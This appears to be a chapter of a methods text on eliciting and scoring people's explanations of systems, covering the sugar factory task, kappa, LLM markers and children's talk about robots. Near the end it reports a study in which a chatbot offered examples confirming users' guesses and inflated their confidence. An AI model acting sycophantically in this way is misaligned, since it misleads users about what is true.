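The emoji chatbot is based on a much older task, in which people tried to influence the friendliness of a simulated person. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reported three experiments with tasks of this kind. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud as they worked.

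One of the tasks was a simulated sugar factory. Participants chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep production at a target. The factory followed a simple rule:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers were counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12. If the factory had just made 5,000 tons, hiring 800 workers would produce 11,000. On about two-thirds of the turns, the program also randomly raised or lowered the output by 1,000 tons.

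Across several conditions, people who controlled the system well tended to do slightly worse on the written questions. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two competing kinds of learning, only one of which people can put into words. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation. They treated the factory as a finite-state machine with 144 combinations of output and workforce. Good controllers keep the factory near the target and so see few of these combinations, while bad controllers see many. The written questions covered the whole range, which favoured the bad controllers.

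In the first experiment, 38 students completed two blocks of 30 turns with a target of 9,000 tons. In the second block, students who saw more different combinations spent less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between time on target and correct answers was only −0.10, which could be due to chance. It became −0.73 when the researchers excluded ten students who had mostly done well or badly at both. This figure is weak evidence, because removing people who are good at both or bad at both tends to create a negative correlation.

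But seeing more of the system does not always help. In the second experiment, with 81 students, those given a new target in each block saw about 40 different combinations on average, compared with 31 for those whose target stayed the same. Yet they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. They may have seen too many combinations too few times to remember them.

Buchner and colleagues pointed out that tests can unfairly penalise good controllers for not learning about states that never came up. Counting what each participant has seen, as Tikhonov and DeDeo did with the chatbot, avoids this. But people can also sometimes control a system without learning how it responds, and counting does not solve that problem.

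Five of the 38 students said that it was important to employ about 900 workers to get 9,000 tons of sugar. This strategy matches the number of workers to the target output and ignores the previous output, which is half of the rule. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who always employed 900 workers. These players were on target for an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, while the real students managed about 8 in the first block and 9 in the second. Researchers therefore need to compare control scores with the results of a fixed strategy as well as with random play. Buchner and colleagues also asked all the students how they went about the task, but the answers varied so much that the researchers found no systematic way to evaluate them.

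## Scoring the explanations people write

Written explanations are easier to mark if researchers decide what counts as a right answer before reading any. Suppose participants have watched the faulty parcel sorter, which should send all small parcels to lane B but sends the small red ones to lane A. The researchers want to know who understood the fault.

Researchers first need a question that does not give the answer away. Participants who are asked "Which parcels does the sorter get wrong?" learn that there is a fault, and those who are asked "Does colour affect the lane?" learn where to look. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, made a more neutral request about a game-playing AI: "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method." However, people leave out things they know when a question is open.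 Someone who noticed the misplaced red parcels may describe only the intended rule, thinking that this is what the researchers want. Researchers can then ask a narrower question, such as "Did the sorter ever make a mistake, and if so, when?", as long as participants cannot change their first answer.

The next step is to list the elements of the true rule. The fault has two, "small" and "red", and affects only parcels that are both. The marking guide sets out what a participant has to write to get credit for each element. It should also allow equivalent answers, such as "anything large or red goes to lane A".

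Some true statements deserve no credit because they only repeat what the participant was told. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out the unwritten rules of simulated communities. They gave a separate label to statements that only repeated the agents' instructions. Similarly, a participant who writes only that the sorter puts parcels into two lanes has shown no understanding of the fault.

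Researchers who write the scoring guide after reading the answers may unintentionally shape it to favour the result they hope for. To avoid this, they can test a draft on answers from a pilot study and leave those answers out of the results.

Markers should not know which condition each participant was in. *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) used 20 outside markers, who classified each answer without knowing the condition or even the purpose of the study. Participants' explanations can also reveal the condition. For example, a participant who writes "the bar for red was always the longest" must have seen a display with bars. Someone who is not marking can remove such phrases before marking begins, if the answer still makes sense without them.

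### Four answers about one fault

Four participants, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, describe the fault differently. The table compares their descriptions with the true fault, "small and red", and shows which of the eight parcel types each participant would get wrong if they predicted the lane from their description.

| Participant's answer | Parcels predicted wrongly | Correct predictions | Correct elements | Missing elements | Irrelevant elements |
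|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: there is no fault | Small red starred, small red plain | 6 of 8 | None | Small, red | None |
| Ben: small starred parcels go wrong | Small red plain, small blue starred | 6 of 8 | Small | Red | Star |
| Cara: all small parcels go wrong | Small blue starred, small blue plain | 6 of 8 | Small | Red | None |
| Dan: small red starred parcels go wrong | Small red plain | 7 of 8 | Small, red | None | Star |

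Ana, Ben and Cara have the same prediction score but make different mistakes. Ana misses both types the sorter gets wrong, while Cara expects errors on two types it handles correctly. Ben makes one mistake of each kind. Cara needs to learn that colour matters, Dan needs to disregard the star, and Ben needs to do both.

Reporting the three counts separately is more informative than combining them into one score, which would hide some differences between participants. If markers subtract irrelevant elements from correct ones, Ana and Ben both score 0, although Ben has noticed that size matters. Cara and Dan both score 1, although Dan knows both elements and predicts better.

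The counts also do not show whether an answer was reasonable given the parcels that participant saw. Dan's answer would be reasonable if he never saw a small, red, plain parcel.

### Whole answers, elements and forms

The simplest method is to mark each answer right or wrong as a whole. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used this method in an experiment where people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. An answer counted as correct only if it gave this as the sole requirement, so "even numbers increasing by two" and "any three numbers" both counted as wrong.

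This suits a study that asks how many people found the exact rule, but it cannot detect partial progress. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan would all be marked wrong. If an explanation helped everyone in a group move from Ana's answer to Dan's, the group's score would stay at zero.

A graded scale loses less information. On the seven-point scale that Li and colleagues used, an explanation gets a 7 if it states the right rule in different words, a 6 if it has a minor error or one extra condition, and a 1 if it states an unrelated rule. Dan would get a 6, but a reader still couldn't tell from the score whether he left something out or added something.

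Counting elements shows what kind of mistake someone made, but a simple count ignores how the elements fit together. Suppose a fifth participant says that parcels go wrong if they are small *or* red. She has named both correct elements and no irrelevant ones, so her counts are perfect. Yet her rule predicts only four of the eight types correctly, fewer than Ana's claim that there is no fault does.

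Structured forms like Schrills and Franke's selection list can also record the relations, and they leave little for a marker to interpret. For the parcel sorter, a form could ask participants to complete the sentence "Parcels go wrong if they are…" by choosing small, large or any size; red, blue or any colour; and starred, plain or either. These choices allow 27 answers, so someone choosing at random would give the exact fault about 4% of the time but would pick at least one of the fault's two elements 56% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare element counts with what guessing would produce.

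The form also limits what people can say. They cannot use it to express "small or red", or a belief that the sorter makes mistakes when it is tired. The form may also suggest ideas, since a participant who had never thought about stars sees them listed as a possible cause. If researchers use both methods, they should ask the written question before giving participants the form.

With either method, markers can work out what a clearly stated rule predicts for each type of parcel and compare this with the participant's own predictions. If Cara says that all small parcels go wrong but correctly predicts where the small blue ones go, she is not using the rule she wrote down.

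### Two markers and Cohen's kappa

Even with a good guide, markers have to interpret vague answers. If someone writes that "the bright ones" go wrong, one marker may take this to mean red and another may not. Two people should mark the same answers independently and report how often they agree before discussing their differences.

The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two markers who almost always say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

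κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each marker says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two markers read 50 answers and decide whether each one mentions colour and whether it mentions the star.

| Element | Both say yes | Only the first says yes | Only the second says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
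|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Star | 1 | 5 | 5 | 39 | 80% | 0.05 |

For colour, each marker says yes to half of the answers. The chance that both say yes is 0.5 × 0.5 and the chance that both say no is the same, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. For the star, each marker says yes to only 12% of the answers, so pₑ is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.79, and 80% agreement is barely better than chance. The markers agree on only one of the 11 answers in which either found a star.

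Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, compared a language model's marks with those of human experts on interviews with mathematics teachers. For one of the four themes, the model's marks matched the experts' on 93% of the interviews, but kappa was only 0.20.

By convention, a kappa above about 0.6 counts as substantial agreement, but this threshold is arbitrary. When very few participants mention an element, one or two disagreements can change kappa a lot. Publishing the four counts for each element, as in the table, lets readers judge the agreement for themselves. An average over all the elements could hide disagreement between the markers about the most important one.

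### Describing a game-playing agent

Anderson and colleagues scored written answers in an experiment with 124 people with no AI training. Participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose a target in one of four areas. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. Participants predicted each choice and gave their reasons before seeing what the agent did.

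One group got no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw reward bars, which showed how many points of each type, such as damage to enemy forts, the agent expected from each choice. The last group saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked.

The agent had learned to play over the course of 30,000 games, so nobody had written its rules. The researchers based their scoring guide on four ideas that its designers wanted the agent to follow: act consistently, maximise the score, attack enemies and not friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. Each idea was worth 25 points. Participants could earn extra points for subtler observations, and lost up to 15 for a mistake such as saying that the agent tried to protect itself.

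Six researchers wrote the marking guide after reading the answers to decide what to look for, and the team fixed the points before marking the full set. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, marked the same 20% of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement. One of them then marked the rest. The researchers tried different bonus and deduction sizes, which made little difference to the comparison between groups.

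People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored clearly higher than those who saw neither. The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. Reward bars made a clear difference overall, but the effect of saliency maps could have been due to chance.

Some of the improvement may have come from vocabulary, as with the labels on the R5 robot's display. Saying that the agent tried to maximise its score earned 25 points, and 36 of the 46 people who said this had seen the reward bars, which showed the points the agent expected. Simple answers could also score well under the guide. Stating that the agent always attacked enemies when it could would earn 50 points, half of the basic total, with 25 for consistency and 25 for preferring enemies.

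Some people noticed a flaw that nobody had planted, which is a better sign of understanding. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random, and it still predicted penalties for this after it had stopped. Eight of the 62 people who saw reward bars described this mistaken prediction, compared with none of the 62 who did not see them.

Better descriptions did not reliably come with better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with none did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to use all the information and found it confusing. People without any could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to work at one of those three points.

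### A redesigned interface

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, also found that descriptions and predictions did not improve together. In their study, 69 people watched two AI agents play noughts and crosses on a larger board, where players needed four in a row to win. Thirty-five of them used an interface that the developers had revised to suit people with different ways of solving problems, and 34 used the original. The revised version showed, for example, the agent's estimated chance of winning from each square and its top five moves.

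The agent's creator chose ten statements for the marking guide and decided roughly how many points each should be worth. In the final version, participants gained 15 points for saying that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying that it was learning. Pairs of markers agreed on 80% to 82% of the answers they both marked.

Average scores were 129 with the new interface and 109 with the old one. The researchers tested only for an improvement, which gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.098. The researchers also compared four sets of weights before choosing one. All four ranked participants in nearly the same order, but with a result this close to the threshold, choosing the weights before calculating any scores would have been safer.

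The correct statements in the guide add up to only 52 points, so people must have earned points for the same statement more than once. Participants answered questions after every move they predicted and after every game, which gave them many chances to repeat themselves. The score therefore partly measures how often people mentioned a correct idea. Counting each idea only once per person would measure what they knew without rewarding repetition.

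The researchers also found that the amount of random noise in the agent's play had varied between games. Participants would in effect have been describing several agents, so the researchers discarded the answers to the general question about how the agent worked. Under the guide, people still lost points for calling the agent random, even though its play included some noise.

Predictions were no better with the new interface, and may have been slightly worse. In one case, the agent chose a square that was not on the previous turn's list of top moves. Only 8 of the 35 people with the new interface predicted that square, compared with 20 of the 34 with the old one. The list helped people see that the agent followed its own scores, but some seem to have relied on it after the position had changed.

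### Language models as markers

Marking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so some researchers now use language models. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) covers a similar task, judging descriptions of small mechanisms inside neural networks. The paper measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Language models and people agreed well on the quality of the descriptions (0.75), but much less on whether an explainer's plan for testing its own account was sound (0.48). People also agreed less with each other about the plans, so the models don't account for all of the disagreement.

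The kappa between a model and people is easier to interpret when compared with the kappa between people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether AI responses broke given rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and a person and 0.76 between two people, so replacing one human marker with the model would have lowered agreement only slightly.

Agreement between models is not a substitute for this comparison, because the models could all misread an answer in the same way. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three language models to mark free-text survey answers, and their median kappa was 0.88. The paper notes that this shows the marking was consistent, not that people would have agreed with it.

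Asking a model about one element at a time may help. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model checked whether AI agents had completed each subgoal on a list, and its kappa with a human marker was between 0.84 and 0.92, though the samples contained only 42 and 31 subgoals. Separate questions also make the model's reasons easier to check. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a model's overall ratings of AI behaviour were close to people's, but the model and the people often picked different criteria to justify their ratings. A model could similarly give Dan's answer a sensible mark while crediting him for the star.

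Clearer instructions can improve a model's marking, but researchers have to test them on new answers. Tang and colleagues refined their instructions until the model's agreement with human experts (kappa) exceeded 0.61 on five interviews. On 60 new interviews, the same instructions produced a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.60 when the researchers also told the model to work through the evidence in four steps. With the unrefined instructions, adding those steps lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.36.

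Human marks can be wrong too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people and five language models labelled teachers' messages to an AI system. The models agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other. But an expert who compared pairs of labels without knowing who had produced them preferred the human label 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered more, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8's labels to the human ones in 59% of comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 37%. Another expert might have judged differently. A known-rule study avoids part of this problem because the researchers know how the system works, but they still have to decide what a participant meant.

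How researchers check a marking model can also inflate agreement. To test the model that marked answers in *NormGym*, Li and colleagues showed 30 people its marks and reasons and asked whether they agreed. The participants agreed in 70% of cases, disagreed in 14% and were neutral in the rest. People who see a mark first may accept it even if they would have given a different one, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with independent marks.

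Batista and Griffiths do not report comparing the language model's marks with those of human markers. They had planned to use one language model to mark the rules people stated, but switched to another that was cheaper and easier for them to use. About 6% of people who talked to an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 14% of those whose chatbot gave examples that contradicted their guesses. With roughly 100 people in each group, the difference is about eight people, so a few marking errors could matter. A few errors would not explain the larger gap between 6% and the 30% success rate among people who saw random examples.

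Errors do the most damage when they affect one group more than another. Models can be lenient. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model gave higher marks than two human raters for how well responses drew on psychology. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups understand the sorter's fault, but one group has seen an explanation full of technical terms. If those terms in their answers lead the model to accept 10% of the group's wrong answers, 28% of the group will appear to understand the fault.

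To check the model's marks for bias between conditions, two people should mark a random sample of answers from each condition without seeing those marks. The researchers can then compare average marks, as well as kappa, within each condition. If the model gives higher marks than the human markers do in one condition, people should mark all of the answers.

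## Mistakes people make when explaining a system

People who learn where a system fails may describe the fault too narrowly or too broadly. When explaining a chatbot's replies, people tend to overlook less likely paths to a reply and blame the latest input. They may also credit a system with wants or assume that it thinks as they do. Some may keep an explanation that the system's behaviour has already contradicted, or look only for cases that support it.

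### Wants in place of rules

Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it “want” or “was it programmed to...”?*, studied six children aged five and six in Israel. In five weekly sessions, each child watched a small Lego robot and told an interviewer what it was doing. The child then programmed the robot to do something new by dragging pictures of actions into boxes, one for each condition. The researchers divided the children's talk about the robots they had watched into 341 utterances.

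Each robot followed a short list of condition-action pairs. The simplest had one pair, "if the sensor sees light, go forward", so a torch could lead it out of a dark cave. The next had two pairs, which made it go forward on white paper and turn left on the dark rug around it, so it followed the paper's edge. The last two robots had four pairs each.

Some descriptions were psychological, such as "He's searching for where there's more white paper." Others were technological, meaning they referred to the robot's sensors, movements or program. Calling the robot "he" did not count as psychological, since Hebrew has no neutral pronoun. The table shows how many children described each robot in each way before the interviewer asked about specific details.

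| What the robot did | Condition-action pairs | Technological only | Both | Psychological only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a torch out of a cave | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Circled the edge of a sheet of paper | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Flashed on dark spots and turned when it wore a hat | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crossed a chequerboard, differently with a hat on | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Levy and Mioduser conclude that the children saw the simplest robot as a machine, described what the robot wanted when its behaviour became harder to follow, and returned to technological or combined descriptions as they gained experience of programming. The return is the least certain part of this conclusion because the researchers lost the recordings of one child's first two tasks, and that child gave one of the two purely technological descriptions of each later robot. The other five children gave three such descriptions of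 the first robot, none of the second, and one of each later robot.

Mioduser and Levy (2010), in *Making Sense by Building Sense*, give better evidence that programming matters. They analysed what the same children said about robots they had just programmed. As these robots became more complex, some children moved from psychological to technological descriptions, the opposite of what happened with robots they had only watched. But the children always watched a robot before programming one at the same level, so they also had more practice by the time they described the robots they had programmed.

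Children probably talk about what a robot wants because it is a short way to describe what the robot does. Levy and Mioduser point out that a single goal can stand for several rules, which helps a child who cannot untangle them. The children could often give the rules when asked. After questions about particular conditions or actions, 19 of 22 descriptions were purely technological and none was purely psychological. However, a question such as "What is the robot doing on the rug?" is about an action, so children tend to answer by describing one. The researchers had also encouraged talk of feelings by including a programming task to make the robot afraid of a torch.

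*Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior* (Kuperman and Mioduser, 2012) reports a different result with ten children whose kindergarten had taught technological thinking for five years. Most of the 684 relevant statements were technological, and the children did not talk more about wants when the tasks were harder. The share of human-like language was 39% for the two easier tasks and 33% for the hardest.

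According to the article's tables, children used human-like language in 50% of their statements about robots they watched and 34% of those about robots they programmed. For the hardest task, the figures were 64% and 30%, although the 64% is based on only 22 statements. The overall share in the tables is 36%. The article's text gives it as 16%, which seems to be a mix-up, because the counts behind that figure match the number of statements children made while watching robots and while programming them.

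The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The later one counted every statement, so talkative children had more influence on the results. Most statements were also made during programming, where the earlier study too had found more technological language. The children were also used to talking about technology. Kuperman and Mioduser add that some human-like phrases were just a convenient way to talk. One child said "I have left the maze" when the robot got out, then explained that he had directed it.

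### When a want is a useful summary

A child who says that the robot doesn't want to see the rug can correctly predict that it will turn at the edge of the paper. This explanation fails when the robot is in the middle of a large rug. A robot that wanted to get back to the paper would look for it, but this one would keep turning left because its sensor would detect only dark. An experimenter who knows the rules can ask participants to predict what will happen in situations like this, where the supposed want and the rules would lead to different behaviour. Their predictions show whether they are using the want as shorthand for the rules or have misunderstood the robot.

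Experts can make the same mistake. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that researchers from the US defence department's explainable-AI programme trained to play Amidar, a video game in which the player visits every part of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers hoped to explain its moves by reasons such as "it went north to visit an unvisited patch".

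One research team's tool for explaining a game-playing agent produced nothing sensible. After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect that the problem was the agent. They removed enemies, marked patches as already visited and moved the player to other parts of the board. Each change made the agent's score fall sharply, even when the game was no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy of avoiding enemies or seeking out new patches. Explaining its moves by what it was trying to do had worked well for the ordinary game, but led to wrong predictions as soon as the game changed.

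### Taking a sequence of events for a rule

A person may also describe what a system did without saying what made it do so. Mioduser, Levy and Talis (2007), in *Episodes to scripts to rules*, divided the kindergarten children's descriptions into three types:

- **Episodes** list events that happened once. One girl said that the robot was "going backwards, forwards and turning".
- **Scripts** describe a sequence that repeats, usually after some trigger. For example, the robot goes along, meets an obstacle, turns and goes the other way, then meets another obstacle and does the same again.
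- **Rules** connect a condition with an action, whatever happened before. One boy said that the robot turns when someone puts a hat on it.

All five children recorded doing the simplest task used a rule to describe the robot. Only one of the six used a rule for the hardest robot before the interviewer helped, and the others mostly gave scripts. Episodes were rare, and appeared when a child had just met a new robot or when the interviewer did something that upset the child's expectations. For example, a girl called Naomi was describing how the robot went round the edge of the paper. When the interviewer moved it to the middle and it drove straight ahead, she went back to listing its moves one by one.

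Mioduser and colleagues propose that people learn a rule in three stages. First they attend to the robot's actions. Then they notice that something in the surroundings sets off a familiar sequence. Finally, they give the conditions as much attention as the actions and can connect the two without referring to time. The researchers did not see every child pass through all three stages. They inferred the order partly from how children fell back on scripts and episodes when the task became harder, and assumed that in easy tasks the stages go by too quickly to notice.

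The researchers also classified each description by its form, regardless of whether it was correct. "It wants to be only on black squares" counted as a rule, although it was psychological and left out the effect of the hat. To measure what people understood, researchers would have to score form and accuracy separately.

A script can mix the experimenter's habits with the system's behaviour. The chequerboard robot drove straight ahead when it wore a hat. Without one, it turned on white squares and backed up on black ones. (The article's summary of the task reverses the hat rule, but the rules Levy and Mioduser list and the children's answers both match this version.) A boy named Ofer noticed that the robot turned and then the interviewer put a hat on it. The pattern was real, but the interviewer caused part of it. When she asked what the robot would do with a hat on, he correctly said it would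 go forward.

An experimenter can expose this mistake by changing the order of events while keeping the rules the same, for example by having the interviewer add the hat at different moments. If the interviewer always waits for the robot to turn first, a child who has learned the sequence will do as well as one who has learned the rule.

### Leaving out rules

The children were better at programming robots than at describing them. Mioduser and Levy report that the children built a working program in 23 of 24 sessions and averaged no more than three attempts on any task. Yet after building a robot with four condition-action pairs, they described about two on average.

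*Approaching complexity through planful play*, a companion study, describes two ways the children simplified what they had built when explaining it. "Pruning" meant ignoring part of the program, while "fusing" meant combining several rules into one. For example, one child programmed a robot with two light sensors to cross a winding black bridge. It went forward when both sensors detected black, turned one way or the other when only one did, and needed a fourth instruction for when neither did. She said that the robot goes to the black when it is on white, and continues when it is on black. Her explanation gives the purpose of the turns but omits how the sensors determine their direction.

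The children had more help with programming the robots than with describing them, so we can't conclude that they knew more than they could put into words. For robots with four pairs, the interviewer usually had to point out relevant details and break the problem down. The screen also showed a separate box for every combination of conditions, so the children could see how many instructions they needed. They then described the finished robot without help.

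When the interviewer helped the same children describe the hardest robot they had watched, four of the six gave all four pairs and the other two gave three. Children may therefore be worse at describing a robot than at programming one mostly because they get less help with describing. An experimenter could test this by asking children to describe a robot using the same empty boxes they use to program it.

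Programming seemed to change the form descriptions took. For the hardest task, 83% of descriptions of programmed robots were rules, compared with 14% for robots that were only watched. *Young Children's Representational Structures of Robots' Behaviors* (2020) also found that children aged five to eight could think in terms of abstract rules when programming robots.

### Assuming that the system reasons as people do

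Adults who know that a system is a machine may still expect it to reach the same conclusions they would. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) models this idea mathematically for people who use a saliency map to help them guess how an AI labelled an image. The map highlights the regions that most influenced the AI.

The model assumes that people start with the label they would choose themselves. They then compare the map with the regions they would have highlighted to justify each label. If the map looks like their own justification for "quill", they become more confident that the AI said "quill". For each label c,

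P(c | map) ∝ P(c) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

P(c) is the probability the person gives to label c before seeing the map. The similarity s is 1 if the map exactly matches the person's own highlighting for that label, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. The constant λ determines how quickly a poor match reduces belief in a label.

For example, suppose someone looks at a picture of a toaster and a quill, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI said "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions they would highlight for "toaster" and 0.8 to those for "quill". If λ is 5, the weight for "toaster" is 0.8 × e^(−3.5), or about 0.024, and the weight for "quill" is 0.2 × e^(−1), or about 0.074. The person should now think there is a 75% chance that the AI said "quill".

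Yang and colleagues tested the model with 89 images and a trained image-recognition network. For each image, participants predicted whether the network had chosen the true label or one other label. The researchers deliberately included many images that the network had mislabelled, so it was correct on only 30.

The 41 people who saw no maps expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time. If they did this equally often for images it got right and wrong, they would have predicted only about 43% of its answers, which is worse than guessing. The 46 other people, who saw the maps, were about 14 percentage points more accurate in their predictions on the images the network got wrong, and slightly less accurate on those it got right.

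To find out which regions people would highlight themselves, the researchers asked two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, to outline the important parts of each image for one label or the other. The model used these outlines and the predictions of people who had seen no maps to calculate what people with maps would say. Its results correlated with people's actual predictions at 0.86 across the images. Some of that agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured rather than predicted. But the full model was more accurate than a version that used only the starting beliefs, so comparing the maps with people's own outlines improved its accuracy.

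The 73% figure has another possible explanation. Most people can recognise the objects in such pictures, so "the AI will see what I see" and "the AI is usually right" lead to the same prediction. The outlines are better evidence that people project their own reasoning, but they came from different participants, and the researchers averaged them. They therefore show what people in general would highlight, and we don't yet know whether each person relies on their own particular view.

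An experiment with a known-rule system could test whether people assume a machine works the way they do or just believe it is accurate, by using a task with no right answer. Participants could sort parcels into two groups however they liked, then predict how a machine would sort them. If those who sorted by colour expected the machine to use colour, and those who sorted by size expected it to use size, a general belief in the machine's accuracy could not explain the difference. The experimenter should assign the machine's rule at random, so that it matches some participants' own method and not others'.

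### Keeping a wrong account

People can hold on to expectations from earlier experience even after using a new system a lot. Druce and colleagues conclude from their work in the explainable-AI programme that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, and that these are often hard to change. In their main user study, people played a small battle game based on StarCraft 2 and could choose when to hand over to an AI helper. Knowing the helper's strengths and weaknesses would help them score well.

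Druce and colleagues recruited people who had played StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours. They believe that these players had strong expectations of how a game AI behaves because they had met many computer-controlled opponents. The game was also fast and complicated, which encouraged simple accounts based on first impressions. The researchers found no significant improvement in players' understanding until they provided explanations. This suggests that playing alongside the AI was not enough, though the study may have missed an improvement. Their conclusion about wrong mental models is also a reflection on the project, and they do not report how many people held each wrong account or for how long.

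In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) interviewed eight office workers over six weeks about a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted, and compared the workers' accounts with how the system worked. The workers gave up some of their early misconceptions about the information it used, but the overall structure of their accounts changed little. Six weeks of ordinary use may include few cases that clearly contradict a wrong account. The study had only eight participants and did not control what each one saw, so it cannot show whether they ignored such cases or never saw any.

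An experimenter who chooses the rules can make sure that everyone sees contradictory evidence, and can calculate how much it should change their minds. Suppose the parcel sorter sends red parcels to lane A and blue ones to lane B, but sends one parcel in ten to the wrong lane at random. A participant who knows about the random errors is 90% sure that the sorter goes by size, with large parcels meant for lane A. The participant thinks colour is the only alternative. Then a large blue parcel goes to lane B. This has a 10% chance of happening if the sorter goes by size and a 90% chance if it goes by colour, so the participant should now be only 50% sure of size. The participant should be 10% sure after a second such parcel and about 1% sure after a third.

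If one parcel contradicts the explanation that the system sorts by size, a participant can reasonably keep that explanation, but keeping it after three such parcels is stubborn. The experimenter can find out why a participant keeps it by asking which lane each of those parcels went to and why. A participant who misremembers the lanes did not take in the evidence, while one who remembers them correctly but calls all three parcels random errors has explained it away.

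### Looking only for confirmation

People who choose their own tests may never meet a case that contradicts their explanation. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with the 2-4-6 task. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other sets of three numbers to find out what it was. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8, 10 and 12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so this set fitted and the wrong idea seemed right. Trying 3, 5 and 9 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers are odd but still fit the rule.

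Testing cases that fit the suspected rule is often sensible, but it fails when that rule is narrower than the true one. Suppose the parcel sorter mishandles all small red parcels. A participant who thinks it mishandles only those with a star can send any number of small red starred parcels without discovering the mistake. But a participant who thinks it mishandles every small parcel will discover the mistake after sending a small blue one, because the sorter will handle it correctly. An experimenter who wants to detect the habit of testing only cases that fit should therefore choose a rule broader than people's likely first guess, as Wason did.

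Batista and Griffiths studied what happens when an AI chooses the examples. Participants tried to find a hidden rule about numbers, not about how the AI worked, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people explain AI systems. Each of the 557 participants saw three sets of numbers, the first of which was 2, 4 and 6. After each set, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot supplied the second and third sets. In four of the groups, it was told either to choose numbers that fitted the participant's guess, to choose numbers that contradicted it, to take numbers from a random list, or to be agreeable. In a fifth group, it had no special instructions about choosing examples.

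Batista and Griffiths argue that examples chosen to fit a guess can mislead even a perfectly rational person who does not know how the chatbot chose them. Such examples are exactly what people would expect to see if their current beliefs were right. Averaged over people and examples, the probability of believing any rule h therefore stays the same:

average P(h | first example, new example) = P(h | first example)

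The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more certain of their guess as they see more examples that fit it.

The confidence ratings fit this argument. They rose by an average of 9.5 points when the chatbot confirmed people's guesses and by 5.4 when it had no special instructions. They fell by 20.6 points when it contradicted the guesses and by 56.8 with random sets. The ordinary chatbot therefore affected confidence much like the one told to confirm people's guesses.

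It is less clear whether the chatbot's confirmation made people less likely to find the even-numbers rule. About 8% found it when the chatbot confirmed their guesses, which is not reliably lower than the rate when it contradicted them. Even with random sets, most people did not find the rule, so much of the fall in confidence came from people who learned that their guess was wrong but did not find the right answer. Of the people given random sets, 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

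Sets chosen to contradict a person's guess may have helped less than random sets because they can still fit similar guesses. When someone suggested "increases by 2", the chatbot might offer 2, 8 and 14, which rules out that guess but still fits "increases by equal steps". A random set is more likely to rule out several such guesses at once. However, all the sets obeyed the true rule, so none could directly contradict a guess that was too broad, such as "any three numbers".

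Because the chatbot chose the examples, the experiment does not show how people would have tested their own ideas. When the system's rule is known, the experimenter can ask participants to state their current explanation and predict the result before each test. A participant who tries only inputs they expect to go wrong is looking for confirmation. The experimenter can then choose an input for which the participant's explanation and the true rule give different results, and see whether they change their explanation.

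## Testing whether a supplied explanation helps

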